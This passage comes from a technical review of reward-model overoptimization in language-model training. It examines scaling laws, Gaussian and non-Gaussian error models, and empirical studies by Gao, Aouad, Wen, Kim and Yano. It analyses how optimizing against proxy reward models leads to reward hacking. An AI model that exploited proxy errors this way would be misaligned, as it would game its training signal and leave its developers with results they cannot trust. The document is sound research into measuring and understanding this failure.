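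The adaptive rule's advantage varied with the task and models. It did better than all the others on competition mathematics problems answered by Mistral-7B and scored by a 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma. It only matched best-of-n on multiple-choice questions answered by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored by Llama-RM. Its results converged to those of the cautious method on grade-school mathematics problems answered by Gemma-2-2B and scored by the Gemma-based reward model.

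An advantage over these baselines could arise even if κ̂ carried no information about errors. When κ₀ is the median estimate, the median α is 1.5, halfway between the exponential and linear weights. A fixed α of 1.5 for every prompt might do just as well, but none of the baselines uses this setting. Shuffling the estimates among prompts would be another useful control. If gold reward stayed the same, the gain would come from the intermediate weights and not from matching them to each prompt.

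Gui and colleagues measured the reliability of top scores against correctness and found that it depends on the language model as well as the reward model. They tested the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. Their reliability measure was +0.130 for responses from Llama 3 8B but −0.127 for responses from Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy fell from its peak to best-of-32 by 1.1 percentage points for the Llama responses and 17.8 for the Claude responses. Because κ̂ uses only scores, it could detect such a reversal only if the spread or position of the top scores also changed.

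Hsu, Lei and Chen don't test directly whether prompts with a large κ̂ have more errors among their top-scoring responses. They generated 4,096 responses to each mathematics problem and checked the answers, so their data would allow this test.

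## Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias: a Gaussian scaling law on non-Gaussian scores (2026)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived a scaling law for the average gain from optimization by assuming that rewards are independent and Gaussian. The law fitted their experiments closely, although none of the four score distributions they examined was Gaussian.

### Comparisons, proxies and test prompts

Aouad and colleagues studied how gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had found this relationship less regular than the one between gold reward and reward model size. The training prompts were 1,000 opening messages from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, generated 600 responses to each prompt. Aouad and colleagues paired these, giving 300 pairs per prompt, and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model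 to label each pair. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labeled pairs.

They increased the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers all 1,000. Training also gets longer as M grows, because each run made a single pass over the data with 600 comparisons per update. The smallest dataset allows one update and the largest allows 500. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same data gave no more gold reward than one, which suggests that training length matters less than data, but this may not hold when training is as short as a single update.

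For the evaluation, the same language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8.0 nats, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain at any N. They also reweighted the responses in proportion to exp(U/β) to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### Selection among independent Gaussian draws

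In the theory, the gold reward of every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A learner sees the results of M comparisons and then has to choose a response, with each response available with probability p. The choice must also stay within a KL budget K. Two limits apply to the expected gain over the base policy:

- With a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than σ√(2K).
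- With M comparisons, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The learner has no information about any other response, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. Together the limits give a gain of order √min(log M, K), so increasing either the amount of data or the KL budget helps only while that one is the tighter constraint.

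Aouad and colleagues also prove that a learner can achieve a gain of this order. Their method takes a fixed set of about √(2M) responses, compares every pair and picks the highest-ranked response available. With 300,000 comparisons, it can rank 774 responses completely. If all of them are available and the KL budget is large enough, the expected gain is 3.17σ, the same as for the best of 774 normal draws. The upper limit is 5.16σ, so the theory establishes how the gain grows but not its exact size.

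Independence between responses is a more doubtful assumption than normality. The test prompts differ from the training prompts, and none of the test responses appeared in the comparisons. Taken literally, the theory sets p to 0 here and predicts no gain. But the proxies did raise gold reward, because a reward model learns features that good responses share. If gold reward depended on a few simple features, a proxy could learn from a modest number of comparisons to score any number of new responses accurately, and the second limit would no longer apply. Aouad and colleagues call reward optimization "analogous" to choosing among independent Gaussian variables, and the theory supports no stronger claim.

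The KL limit also complicates the comparison with the data. N never exceeds 8,192, so K never exceeds 8.0, and log M passes 8.0 at about 3,000 comparisons. If the two terms had equal weight, gains would stop growing there, but they grew up to 300,000. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the constants are free and a small p lowers the data term, but it means the experiments on M test only one half of the law.

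### Gold scores for four prompts

To check the Gaussian assumption, Aouad and colleagues plotted all 8,192 gold scores for each of four test prompts. The prompts concern scrolling in the scripting tool AutoHotkey, an agent that uses modal logic, topics for motivational stories, and questions from a railway recruitment exam. The researchers chose the prompts by topic and ID number without looking at the rewards.

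All four distributions have negative skew, from −0.75 to −0.22. The creative-writing prompt has the strongest skew, and its excess kurtosis is 1.19. These values are too large to be sampling error. For 8,192 normally distributed scores, the standard error is about 0.03 for skewness and 0.05 for excess kurtosis, so even the mildest skew is about eight standard errors from zero. In the normal Q-Q plots, the points deviate from the straight line, particularly in the tails.

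Scores also had long lower tails for Kwa and colleagues' Llama texts and for one of Wan and colleagues' two questions. A competent model that occasionally fails badly would produce this shape.

Four prompts are weak evidence of how common the shape is. Even if only half of all prompts had negative skew, four randomly chosen prompts would all have it one time in 16. The measurements also cover only gold reward. The researchers published no distributions of proxy scores or errors for these prompts, although they had both scores for every response and could have calculated the errors by putting the scores on a common scale and subtracting.

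### Fits to the peak gain

For the main test, the researchers used ten versions of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, trained on exact labels with different values of M. They fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gains under best-of-N for four functions f. The table's last column gives the R² each function would have if gains followed √(log M) exactly, calculated for ten values of M evenly spaced in √(log M), like those in the test.

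| Function of M | Observed R² | R² if √(log M) were exact |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.82 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.60 |

The fits clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M. They can't separate √(log M) from log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. Other slowly growing functions would also be hard to exclude. For example, if √(log M) were exact, a fit using the tenth root of M would still have an R² of 0.98. The free intercept a makes the test even easier to pass, because the law implies gains proportional to the square root, not just linear in it.

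Aouad and colleagues repeated the fits in nine more settings. For the noisy versions, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They also ran paired t-tests comparing √(log M) with each alternative, adjusted for the number of tests. The table shows six of the ten settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | R², √(log M) | R², log M | Adjusted p-value |
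|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| 0.6B | exact | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.00 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.39 |
| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.00 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

√(log M) fits significantly better than log M only for the two larger proxies with exact labels, where the adjusted p-values are below 0.05 for both methods. In those settings, the R² for √(log M) is between 0.970 and 0.989. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better, but the difference is well within what chance could produce.

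Even there, √(log M) may not be exactly the right curve. For the largest proxy under reweighting, √M has an R² of 0.721 and M has 0.476, well below the 0.82 and 0.60 they would have if gains followed √(log M) exactly. Gains for this proxy probably flatten somewhat faster than √(log M), which would also explain why log M fits worse.

The results with noisy labels are better than the theory guarantees. Aouad and colleagues' proof bounds the reward lost when noisy labels put responses in the wrong order. If gold reward has a standard deviation of one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, the bound falls below one standard deviation only at around 10⁷⁰ comparisons. For smaller datasets, the proof relies on choosing the better of two responses, which gives a much weaker guarantee. The researchers suggest that noise needs more data to average out, which may be why the noisy fits are looser.

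### Why negative skew does not break the upper limit

The limit σ√(2K) doesn't require normal scores. For any distribution of gold reward V with mean μ, any policy within the KL budget and any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) · log E[exp(t(V − μ))],

where the expectation is over the base policy's responses. If V is normal, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2, and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives the limit σ√(2K). The same limit holds if the logarithm is merely no larger than t²σ²/2 for every positive t.

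Because t is positive, exp(t(V − μ)) is large for high scores and close to zero for very low ones. A long lower tail therefore affects the limit mainly by increasing the standard deviation, and σ must be at least as large as the standard deviation. An upper tail heavier than a normal curve's can break the limit.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used this type of bound earlier in statistics to limit the bias that arises when an analyst reports the most striking of many estimates. They assumed sub-Gaussian estimates, noted that the bound is nearly exact for the maximum of many independent normal variables, and extended it to somewhat heavier tails. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applied it to language models. For a class of heavier tails called sub-gamma, which includes the exponential,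 the bound becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on the tail. The added term is proportional to K, so it exceeds the first term when K is large.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit with an exact formula for the largest possible gain under any score distribution. The gain equals the penalty strength β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the base and optimal policies, one in each direction. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, both divergences, K, equal σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2K).

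The formula can show what skew of the measured size would do. Suppose 92% of responses have a mean score of 0, the other 8% are failures with a mean score of −3, and scores in each group are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The combined distribution has a skewness of −0.78 and an excess kurtosis of 1.20, close to the values for the creative-writing prompt. The table gives the largest possible gain for each distribution, calculated directly and expressed in that distribution's standard deviations.

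| Shape of gold reward | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| Normal with 8% failures | 1.71 | 2.36 | 3.27 |
| Uniform | 1.56 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Exponential | 3.51 | 5.94 | 10.44 |

The failures lower the gain by a nearly constant 15% to 18% at every budget, so a fitted line with a free slope would account for almost all of the reduction. A distribution can therefore be clearly non-Gaussian in its skewness, kurtosis and Q-Q plot and still follow the √K pattern closely.

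Negative skew does not establish a light upper tail, though, because the skew could still be negative if a few responses scored extraordinarily well and many more scored badly. The direct evidence about upper tails comes from other reward models. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, the logarithm of the score density fell along a parabola in the upper tail, as it does for a normal distribution.

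### The matching lower limit needs a Gaussian-like tail

An upper limit alone doesn't produce a scaling law, because actual gains could fall far below it. In the table, the gain for uniform scores stays within the limit σ√(2K) at every budget, but it never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations, the distance from the mean to the top of the range. Doubling K from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02 standard deviations.

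Aouad and colleagues' proof that the predicted growth is achievable relies on the fact that the expected maximum of j independent normal draws grows like √(2 log j). This is not true of a distribution whose upper tail falls off much faster than a normal one. Mroueh shows that best-of-n gains grow at least as fast as √(log n) for large n if, essentially, the upper tail is at least as heavy as that of some normal curve. The law √min(log M, K) therefore holds only if the upper tail is neither much heavier nor much lighter than a normal one, at least over the scores that selection reaches.

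The four gold-score distributions do not show whether this second condition holds. Their negative skew could come from a long lower tail, which is harmless, or from an upper tail that ends abruptly, which would make gains level off early. Fitting a truncated normal curve to the top fifth of the scores, as Li and colleagues did, would help distinguish these cases. With 8,192 responses per prompt, each fit would use more than 1,600 scores.

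The exact formula offers a more direct check. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use only samples from the base policy to estimate the largest possible gain at each KL divergence. In their experiments on summarization and safety, the estimates usually settled within 1,000 responses per prompt, but more slowly at large divergences, where a few high scores dominate the calculation. Applying the method to the gold scores of all 128 prompts would show whether the largest possible gain grows like √K, without assuming any shape for the score distribution.

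In their experiments, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain at every divergence, but policies trained with PPO, GRPO or DPO fell well short of it. The scaling law's good fit under ideal reweighting therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning would follow the same curve.

### What average gains leave open about errors

The theory's assumption about error differs from those in most work on overoptimization. Its proxy score U is the expected gold reward V given all the comparison results, so responses with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold reward of 2. The error X = U − V therefore averages zero at every proxy score, so selecting for a higher proxy score always raises expected gold reward and overoptimization can't occur.

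This error is not independent of gold reward. For a proxy of this kind, the covariance of U and V equals the variance of U, so the covariance of X and V is Var(U) − Var(V), which is negative unless the proxy is perfect. The proxy tends to score the best responses too low and the worst too high because it moves uncertain scores towards the average. The proxies in the experiments came from ordinary training on comparisons, which does not guarantee a proxy of this kind.

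The peak gains don't show whether the trained proxies had it. Aouad and colleagues chose the N with the highest average gold reward on the test prompts, so the fitted values exclude any decline at larger N. Two proxies can have the same peak gain even if gold reward keeps rising for one and collapses soon after the peak for the other.

Two very different errors could also produce the same scaling curve. Suppose first that proxy and gold reward are jointly normal on every prompt, with correlation ρ. The gain in gold reward under best-of-8,192 is then 3.80ρ standard deviations. The square root of log M rises by 40% as the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000. If ρ rose in proportion to it, from 0.30 to 0.42, the gain would follow the law exactly.

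Suppose that the error is independent of gold reward and follows a Student's t-distribution, whose heavy tail makes gold reward peak and then fall. The peak height is near zero when the error's scale is very large, and as the scale shrinks, the height approaches the gain of a perfect proxy within the tested range of N. Each height in between can therefore be produced by some scale, and an error that shrank at the right rate as M grew would match all ten fitted points. The two cases would differ in how gold reward changes with N after the peak.

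## Gao, Schulman and Hilton: what falling gold reward implies about errors (2022)

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how gold reward changes after its peak. As they optimized more strongly for the proxy, average gold reward rose and then fell. This could not happen if proxy and gold reward were jointly normal on every prompt. The result is therefore evidence against Gaussian error, but several other kinds of error could explain the fall.

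### Curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

All the models were versions of GPT-3. In most experiments the base policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered a broad range of written instructions. After training the proxies on the gold model's labels, Gao and colleagues optimized for each one using best-of-n and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty.

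Let R be the average gold reward, with the base policy at 0, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both parameters depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers don't expect its formula to hold near d = 0.

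Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell less when they were optimized against. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

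Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### The regression identity

Gao and colleagues compared these curves with the simplest model of a reward error, in which the proxy U equals gold reward V plus independent noise X. Suppose V and X are normal with mean zero and variances σ² and τ². Among responses with proxy score u, the density of gold reward v is proportional to

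exp(−v²/(2σ²)) · exp(−(u − v)²/(2τ²)).

The first factor is how common responses of quality v are, and the second is how likely the error is to make up the difference u − v. Completing the square in v turns the product into a single normal curve with mean

E(V given U = u) = u · σ²/(σ² + τ²) = u · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

By the regression identity, if gold reward and error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward adds, on average, half a point of gold reward and half a point of error. The slope of gold reward on proxy reward is never negative, so selecting for higher proxy reward never lowers expected gold reward.

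The paper also gives an approximate version of the identity for non-normal errors. Gold reward must still be normal and independent of the error, and the error must always lie within some distance δ of its mean. At any fixed proxy score, the identity then holds up to a remainder that becomes negligible compared with Var(X) as δ shrinks to zero.

The approximation covers only small errors, but a bound on the error limits how far gold reward can fall even when errors are large. If the error never differs from its mean by more than δ, gold reward always lies within δ of the proxy score minus the mean error. Once proxy reward has risen by more than 2δ, gold reward must have risen too, whether or not the error is independent of quality. A long fall in gold reward while proxy reward keeps rising therefore requires large errors.

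Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violates these assumptions or something other than independent noise is at work.

### What a rise followed by a fall rules out

The identity assumes that error and quality are independent, but joint normality alone is enough to exclude a peak. Suppose that on a given prompt U and V are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that V has standard deviation σ. Expected V is then a linear function of U. Best-of-n selects the highest U, which is on average e(n) standard deviations above the mean, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The expected gain in gold reward is therefore

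ρ · σ · e(n).

Only e(n) depends on n, and it always grows with n. Gold reward on the prompt therefore rises with n if ρ is positive and falls if ρ is negative. Both ρ and σ can differ between prompts, but the average gain is still the average of ρσ multiplied by e(n). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves for gold reward: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. Joint normality allows only a steady rise, a steady fall or a flat line.

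It also predicts the shape of the curve before any peak. The table compares e(n) with d, calculated from the usual KL formula for best-of-n.

| n | d | e(n) | e(n)/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 |

The ratio hardly changes, so jointly normal rewards would give an almost straight line against d, bending very slightly upward. The line would be exactly straight for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. A clearly positive β is therefore evidence against joint normality, even for a proxy whose gold reward has not yet started to fall. Average proxy scores under best-of-n also bent slightly downward, which is consistent with left-skewed scores but not with normal ones.

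The fall in gold reward also rules out many non-normal errors. If the error is independent of quality and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the normal, exponential, logistic and uniform distributions, then raising u always shifts the likely values of V upward, whatever the distribution of V. Expected gold reward can then level off but cannot fall. The Gaussian version of Viswanathan and colleagues' noise model meets these conditions, so it can describe an inaccurate reward model but not a decline under best-of-n.

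### Explanations that remain

Three kinds of error can produce a rise followed by a fall:

- The error is independent of quality but occasionally very large. Heavy-tailed error behaves this way, and so does a light-tailed mixture in which a small share of responses have much larger errors than the rest.
- The average error depends on the quality or features of the response. Longer answers might always be better in the training data, for example, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers that are too long.
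- The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its spread is larger among mediocre or poor responses, which then fill the top ranks.

Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation. They expect such failures on unfamiliar responses to account for most of β, and they interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy curve as the effect of independent noise. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it by measuring the proxy's errors on individual responses.

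The best-of-n curve cannot settle the question, because it depends only on the average gold reward at each proxy rank, not on how much gold reward varies among responses at that rank. Let m(q) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank q, meaning those that score higher than a fraction q of all responses to the same prompt. The expected gold reward under best-of-n is the average of m(q) with weight n·qⁿ⁻¹, which shifts towards the top ranks as n grows.

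For example, if a reward model's error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, replacing each response's gold reward with m(q), the average gold reward at its rank, leaves the best-of-n curve unchanged for every n. But the error is then a fixed function of the proxy score and is no longer independent of quality. Any number of intermediate cases would give the same curve.

Averaging over prompts also hides how gold reward changes on individual prompts. Suppose best-of-n raises gold reward by 1 − 1/n on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.2·e(n) on the other half. The average gain peaks at about 0.30 near n = 10 and falls to 0.18 at n = 1,000, even though gold reward only rises or only falls on any given prompt. This cannot happen if the rewards are jointly normal, because every prompt's curve then has the same shape.

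Results for individual questions were much less regular than the averages. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a leaking pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
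| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

This is one random sequence of answers, so the changes in its scores don't show how the expected score changes. The sequence does show errors in the gold model, which scores a pothole above a sponge, the usual answer to the riddle.

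If expected gold reward under best-of-n fell below the base policy's average, that would rule out the first explanation, because error would have to depend on quality on at least some prompts. When error is independent of quality, best-of-n is always at least as likely to select a better response as a worse one, however the error is distributed. Expected gold reward can then fall from its peak, but not below the base policy's average.

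The fitted formula predicts such a fall, because R returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance at which it peaks. This would usually be hard to observe, because the return to zero can require a very large n. According to the formula, if gold reward peaks at n = 10, it returns to zero at about n = 740, but if it peaks at n = 100, it returns to zero at about n = 5 million. The fall is therefore easiest to observe with weak proxies for which gold reward peaks early.

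### Accuracy as a predictor of lost gold reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested the Gaussian model in another way in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two responses correctly. If the error is independent and normal, accuracy determines the gold reward reached through optimization.

Wen and colleagues derived the relationship as an integral and solved it numerically, but it has a simple form. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward, so that ρ² = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). For two responses drawn at random from the same distribution,

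accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The gain in gold reward is ρ² times the gain in proxy reward, by the regression identity. Wen and colleagues call this ratio the degree of overoptimization, although a higher value means less overoptimization. A second ratio is the gold reward gained by selecting on the proxy divided by the gold reward gained by selecting on gold reward directly. It equals ρ under best-of-n.

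| Accuracy | Gold gain / proxy gain (ρ²) | Gold gain / gain from selecting on gold (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

To test the prediction, they trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. They ran best-of-n with n up to 1,280, and PPO without a KL penalty, on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench.

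The measurements followed the predicted trend only loosely. Higher accuracy generally went with a higher ratio of gold to proxy gain, but some pairs were far from the curve. Wen and colleagues plot this but give no measure of fit. They do report the rank correlation between accuracy and the second ratio, which was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different amounts of gold reward.

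The shapes of the curves are stronger evidence against the Gaussian model. Gold reward hardly fell when the gold model was the one trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels reversed. Some pairs of proxy and gold models had similar accuracy in both cases. Under joint normality, gold reward should not decline at any accuracy above 50%.

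Swapping the two models in a pair also tests whether their rewards are jointly normal. If they are, selecting on model A and scoring with model B should recover about the same share of the possible gain as the reverse, because correlation is symmetric. The shares should be equal for a single prompt, but their averages across prompts can differ slightly because prompts with more varied gold rewards count for more. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in these shares, although the accuracies were symmetric.

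The outliers in the main plot are harder to interpret because Wen and colleagues normalized the reward scores before calculating the ratio of gold to proxy gain. If this gave both models' scores the same variance, the Gaussian prediction for the ratio is ρ rather than ρ². At 70% accuracy, that raises the prediction from 0.35 to 0.59. Some apparent departures from the curve could come from this difference in scale.

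The formula applies to random pairs of the policy's own responses, which RewardBench pairs are not. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such benchmarks can mislead when the policy's own outputs are different. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, however, using the policy's own responses did not consistently improve the predictions, and the quality of the responses in each pair mattered more. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO.

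### Later versions of the experiment

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to measure overoptimization. They studied 14 existing open reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, rather than training proxies on a gold model's labels. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem from each of two language models. Gold reward was either the score of a strong reward model or the correctness of the answer.

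They fitted the formula to the proxy and gold curves and defined γ as the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve. This ratio predicted performance well under both best-of-64 and PPO, but it can be large even if gold reward never falls. If proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with equal variance and correlation ρ, γ is (1 − ρ)/ρ, which equals 1 when ρ is 0.5. It therefore combines the harmless loss described by the regression identity with true overoptimization, and can't test whether errors are Gaussian.

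Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy in 16 ways and found that it explained between 1% and 94% of the variation in γ, depending on the method. It explained the least when they compared human-written solutions with wrong answers from an unaligned version of GPT-4, as the mathematics part of RewardBench does. The 94% figure came from comparing three correct and three incorrect answers from randomly chosen models, and counting a success only if every correct answer scored higher than every incorrect one. So some of the scatter that Wen and colleagues found could come from how they measured accuracy.

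Part of the difficulty is that accuracy counts every misranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue theoretically that a wrong score usually does little harm during reinforcement learning if it is below the base policy's average proxy score, or if the base policy rarely produces the response. The second result assumes bounded rewards and limited training, so very rare, extreme scores can still be dangerous. They also developed versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. These usually predicted gold reward after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

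Aouad and colleagues followed the original design more closely, but they tested their scaling law on peak gains, which don't measure any decline after the peak. The three remaining explanations differ in how errors are distributed among responses with the same gold reward, and none of these later studies reports that distribution.

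## Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada: score spread of correct and incorrect answers (2026)

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, compares the reward model scores of correct and incorrect answers on tasks with checkable answers. Quality takes only two values on these tasks, so gold reward V is constant within each group, and the spread of the scores U is also the spread of the errors X = U − V. This makes it easier to measure how errors vary among responses of equal quality, which average gold reward under best-of-n does not show. If error were independent of quality, the two groups' scores would have the same distribution apart from a shift.

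Incorrect answers tend to have more varied scores than correct ones, and Yano and colleagues infer that incorrect answers will often fill the top ranks when n is large. The difference in spread is clear, but the inference is weaker because it requires the extra spread to lie among high scores, and many of the distributions have their longer tail on the low side.

### Ten thousand responses per problem

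The responses came from an earlier study, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 responses per problem to find out how often at least one would be correct. They compared final answers with the known solutions for GSM8K and for MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. They used the proof checker Lean for MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and ran test cases for the programming problems in CodeContests.

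Yano and colleagues used 2,878 pairs of a problem and the language model that answered it (the generator). They scored all 10,000 responses for each pair with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2, producing about 170 million scores. Four of the reward models belong to the Skywork V2 family, one built on Llama and three on Qwen3. The other two are RAMO and a model from the developers of RewardBench 2, both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

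Many of the generators were weak. Brown and colleagues ran 13 of them on 128 MATH problems, so MATH could account for up to 1,664 of the 2,878 pairs. Eight of the 13 were Pythia models, including one with 160 million parameters that solved MATH problems in 0.27% of attempts.

The correctness labels contain some errors. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 GSM8K answers marked correct and found it sound in 96. They also found a GSM8K problem with a wrong reference answer. In CodeContests, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. A correct solution that fails a faulty test is labelled incorrect but may still score highly, which lengthens the upper tail of the incorrect group's scores.

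### Means, variances and skew

The paper gives summary statistics for three combinations of dataset and generator. The table shows six of the 18 rows, with values for correct answers before the slash and for incorrect answers after it. The tail ratio compares the right tail with the left, so a value below 1 means the left tail is longer.

| Problems and generator | Reward model | Mean | Skewness | Variance | Tail ratio |
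|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | −1.1 / −0.97 | 0.49 / 1.4 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | −1.2 / −0.89 | 2.2 / 7.5 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | 11 / 5.7 | 0.32 / −0.41 | 22 / 28 | 1.4 / 0.89 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | Skywork-Qwen-4B | 17 / 11 | 0.03 / 0.39 | 35 / 22 | 1.6 / 1.1 |
| MATH, Pythia 12B | Skywork-Qwen-4B | 5.3 / 1.2 | 0.15 / 0.33 | 17 / 15 | 0.97 / 1.3 |
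| MATH, Pythia 12B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.78 / −5.2 | −0.20 / 0.30 | 19 / 20 | 0.88 / 1.3 |

Correct answers have the higher mean score in all 18 rows, and incorrect answers have the larger variance in 16. The two exceptions are both for the reward model Skywork-Qwen-4B on MATH. On GSM8K, the same model's scores have a variance of 6.3 for incorrect answers and 1.9 for correct ones.

The size of the difference depends heavily on the setting. On GSM8K, the variance for incorrect answers is 1.3 to 3.5 times the variance for correct ones. For Pythia 12B on MATH, the variance for incorrect answers is larger by no more than about 15% under four of the six reward models, and only RAMO shows a large gap (3.7 against 6.9). One plausible reason for the larger differences on GSM8K is that a competent generator's correct answers to an easy problem resemble each other, while its incorrect answers range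 from a slip in the last line to reasoning that is wrong throughout.

Yano and colleagues do not state whether they pooled the scores of all problems or averaged the statistics over problems. The distinction matters because pooling would add differences between problems to both variances. Their goodness-of-fit results provide a check. When a normal curve is the best fit to a sample with variance σ², the average log-likelihood per score is

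−½ · log(2πeσ²).

For Pythia 12B's incorrect answers, scored by Skywork-Qwen-8B, the reported average is −2.9. Allowing for rounding, this implies a typical variance between 17.5 and 21.4 in each fit. For RAMO, the average of −2.4 implies a variance between 6.4 and 7.9. The variances in the summary statistics, 20 and 6.9, fall inside these ranges.

The pass rates for incorrect answers are all multiples of 1/128, and there are 128 MATH problems, so each fit was for a single problem. The summary statistics are therefore probably averages over problems. If they were pooled, differences between problems could account for only a small part of the variance. The other two combinations can't be checked this way, but Yano and colleagues presumably calculated all three in the same way.

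Averages can hide large differences between problems, including problems where the order of the variances reverses.

### How often a normal curve fits

For Pythia 12B on MATH, Yano and colleagues fitted nine families of distributions to the scores of each problem's correct and incorrect answers and checked each fit with the Anderson-Darling test. The table gives the percentage of problems that passed for two reward models and six of the families. The skew-normal is a normal curve with adjustable asymmetry, and the skew-t also has adjustable tails. The generalized normal is symmetric with adjustable tails.

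| Family | Skywork-Qwen-8B, correct | Skywork-Qwen-8B, incorrect | Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, correct | Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41% | 9% | 45% | 23% |
| Student's t | 42% | 9% | 44% | 27% |
| Skew-normal | 56% | 41% | 65% | 43% |
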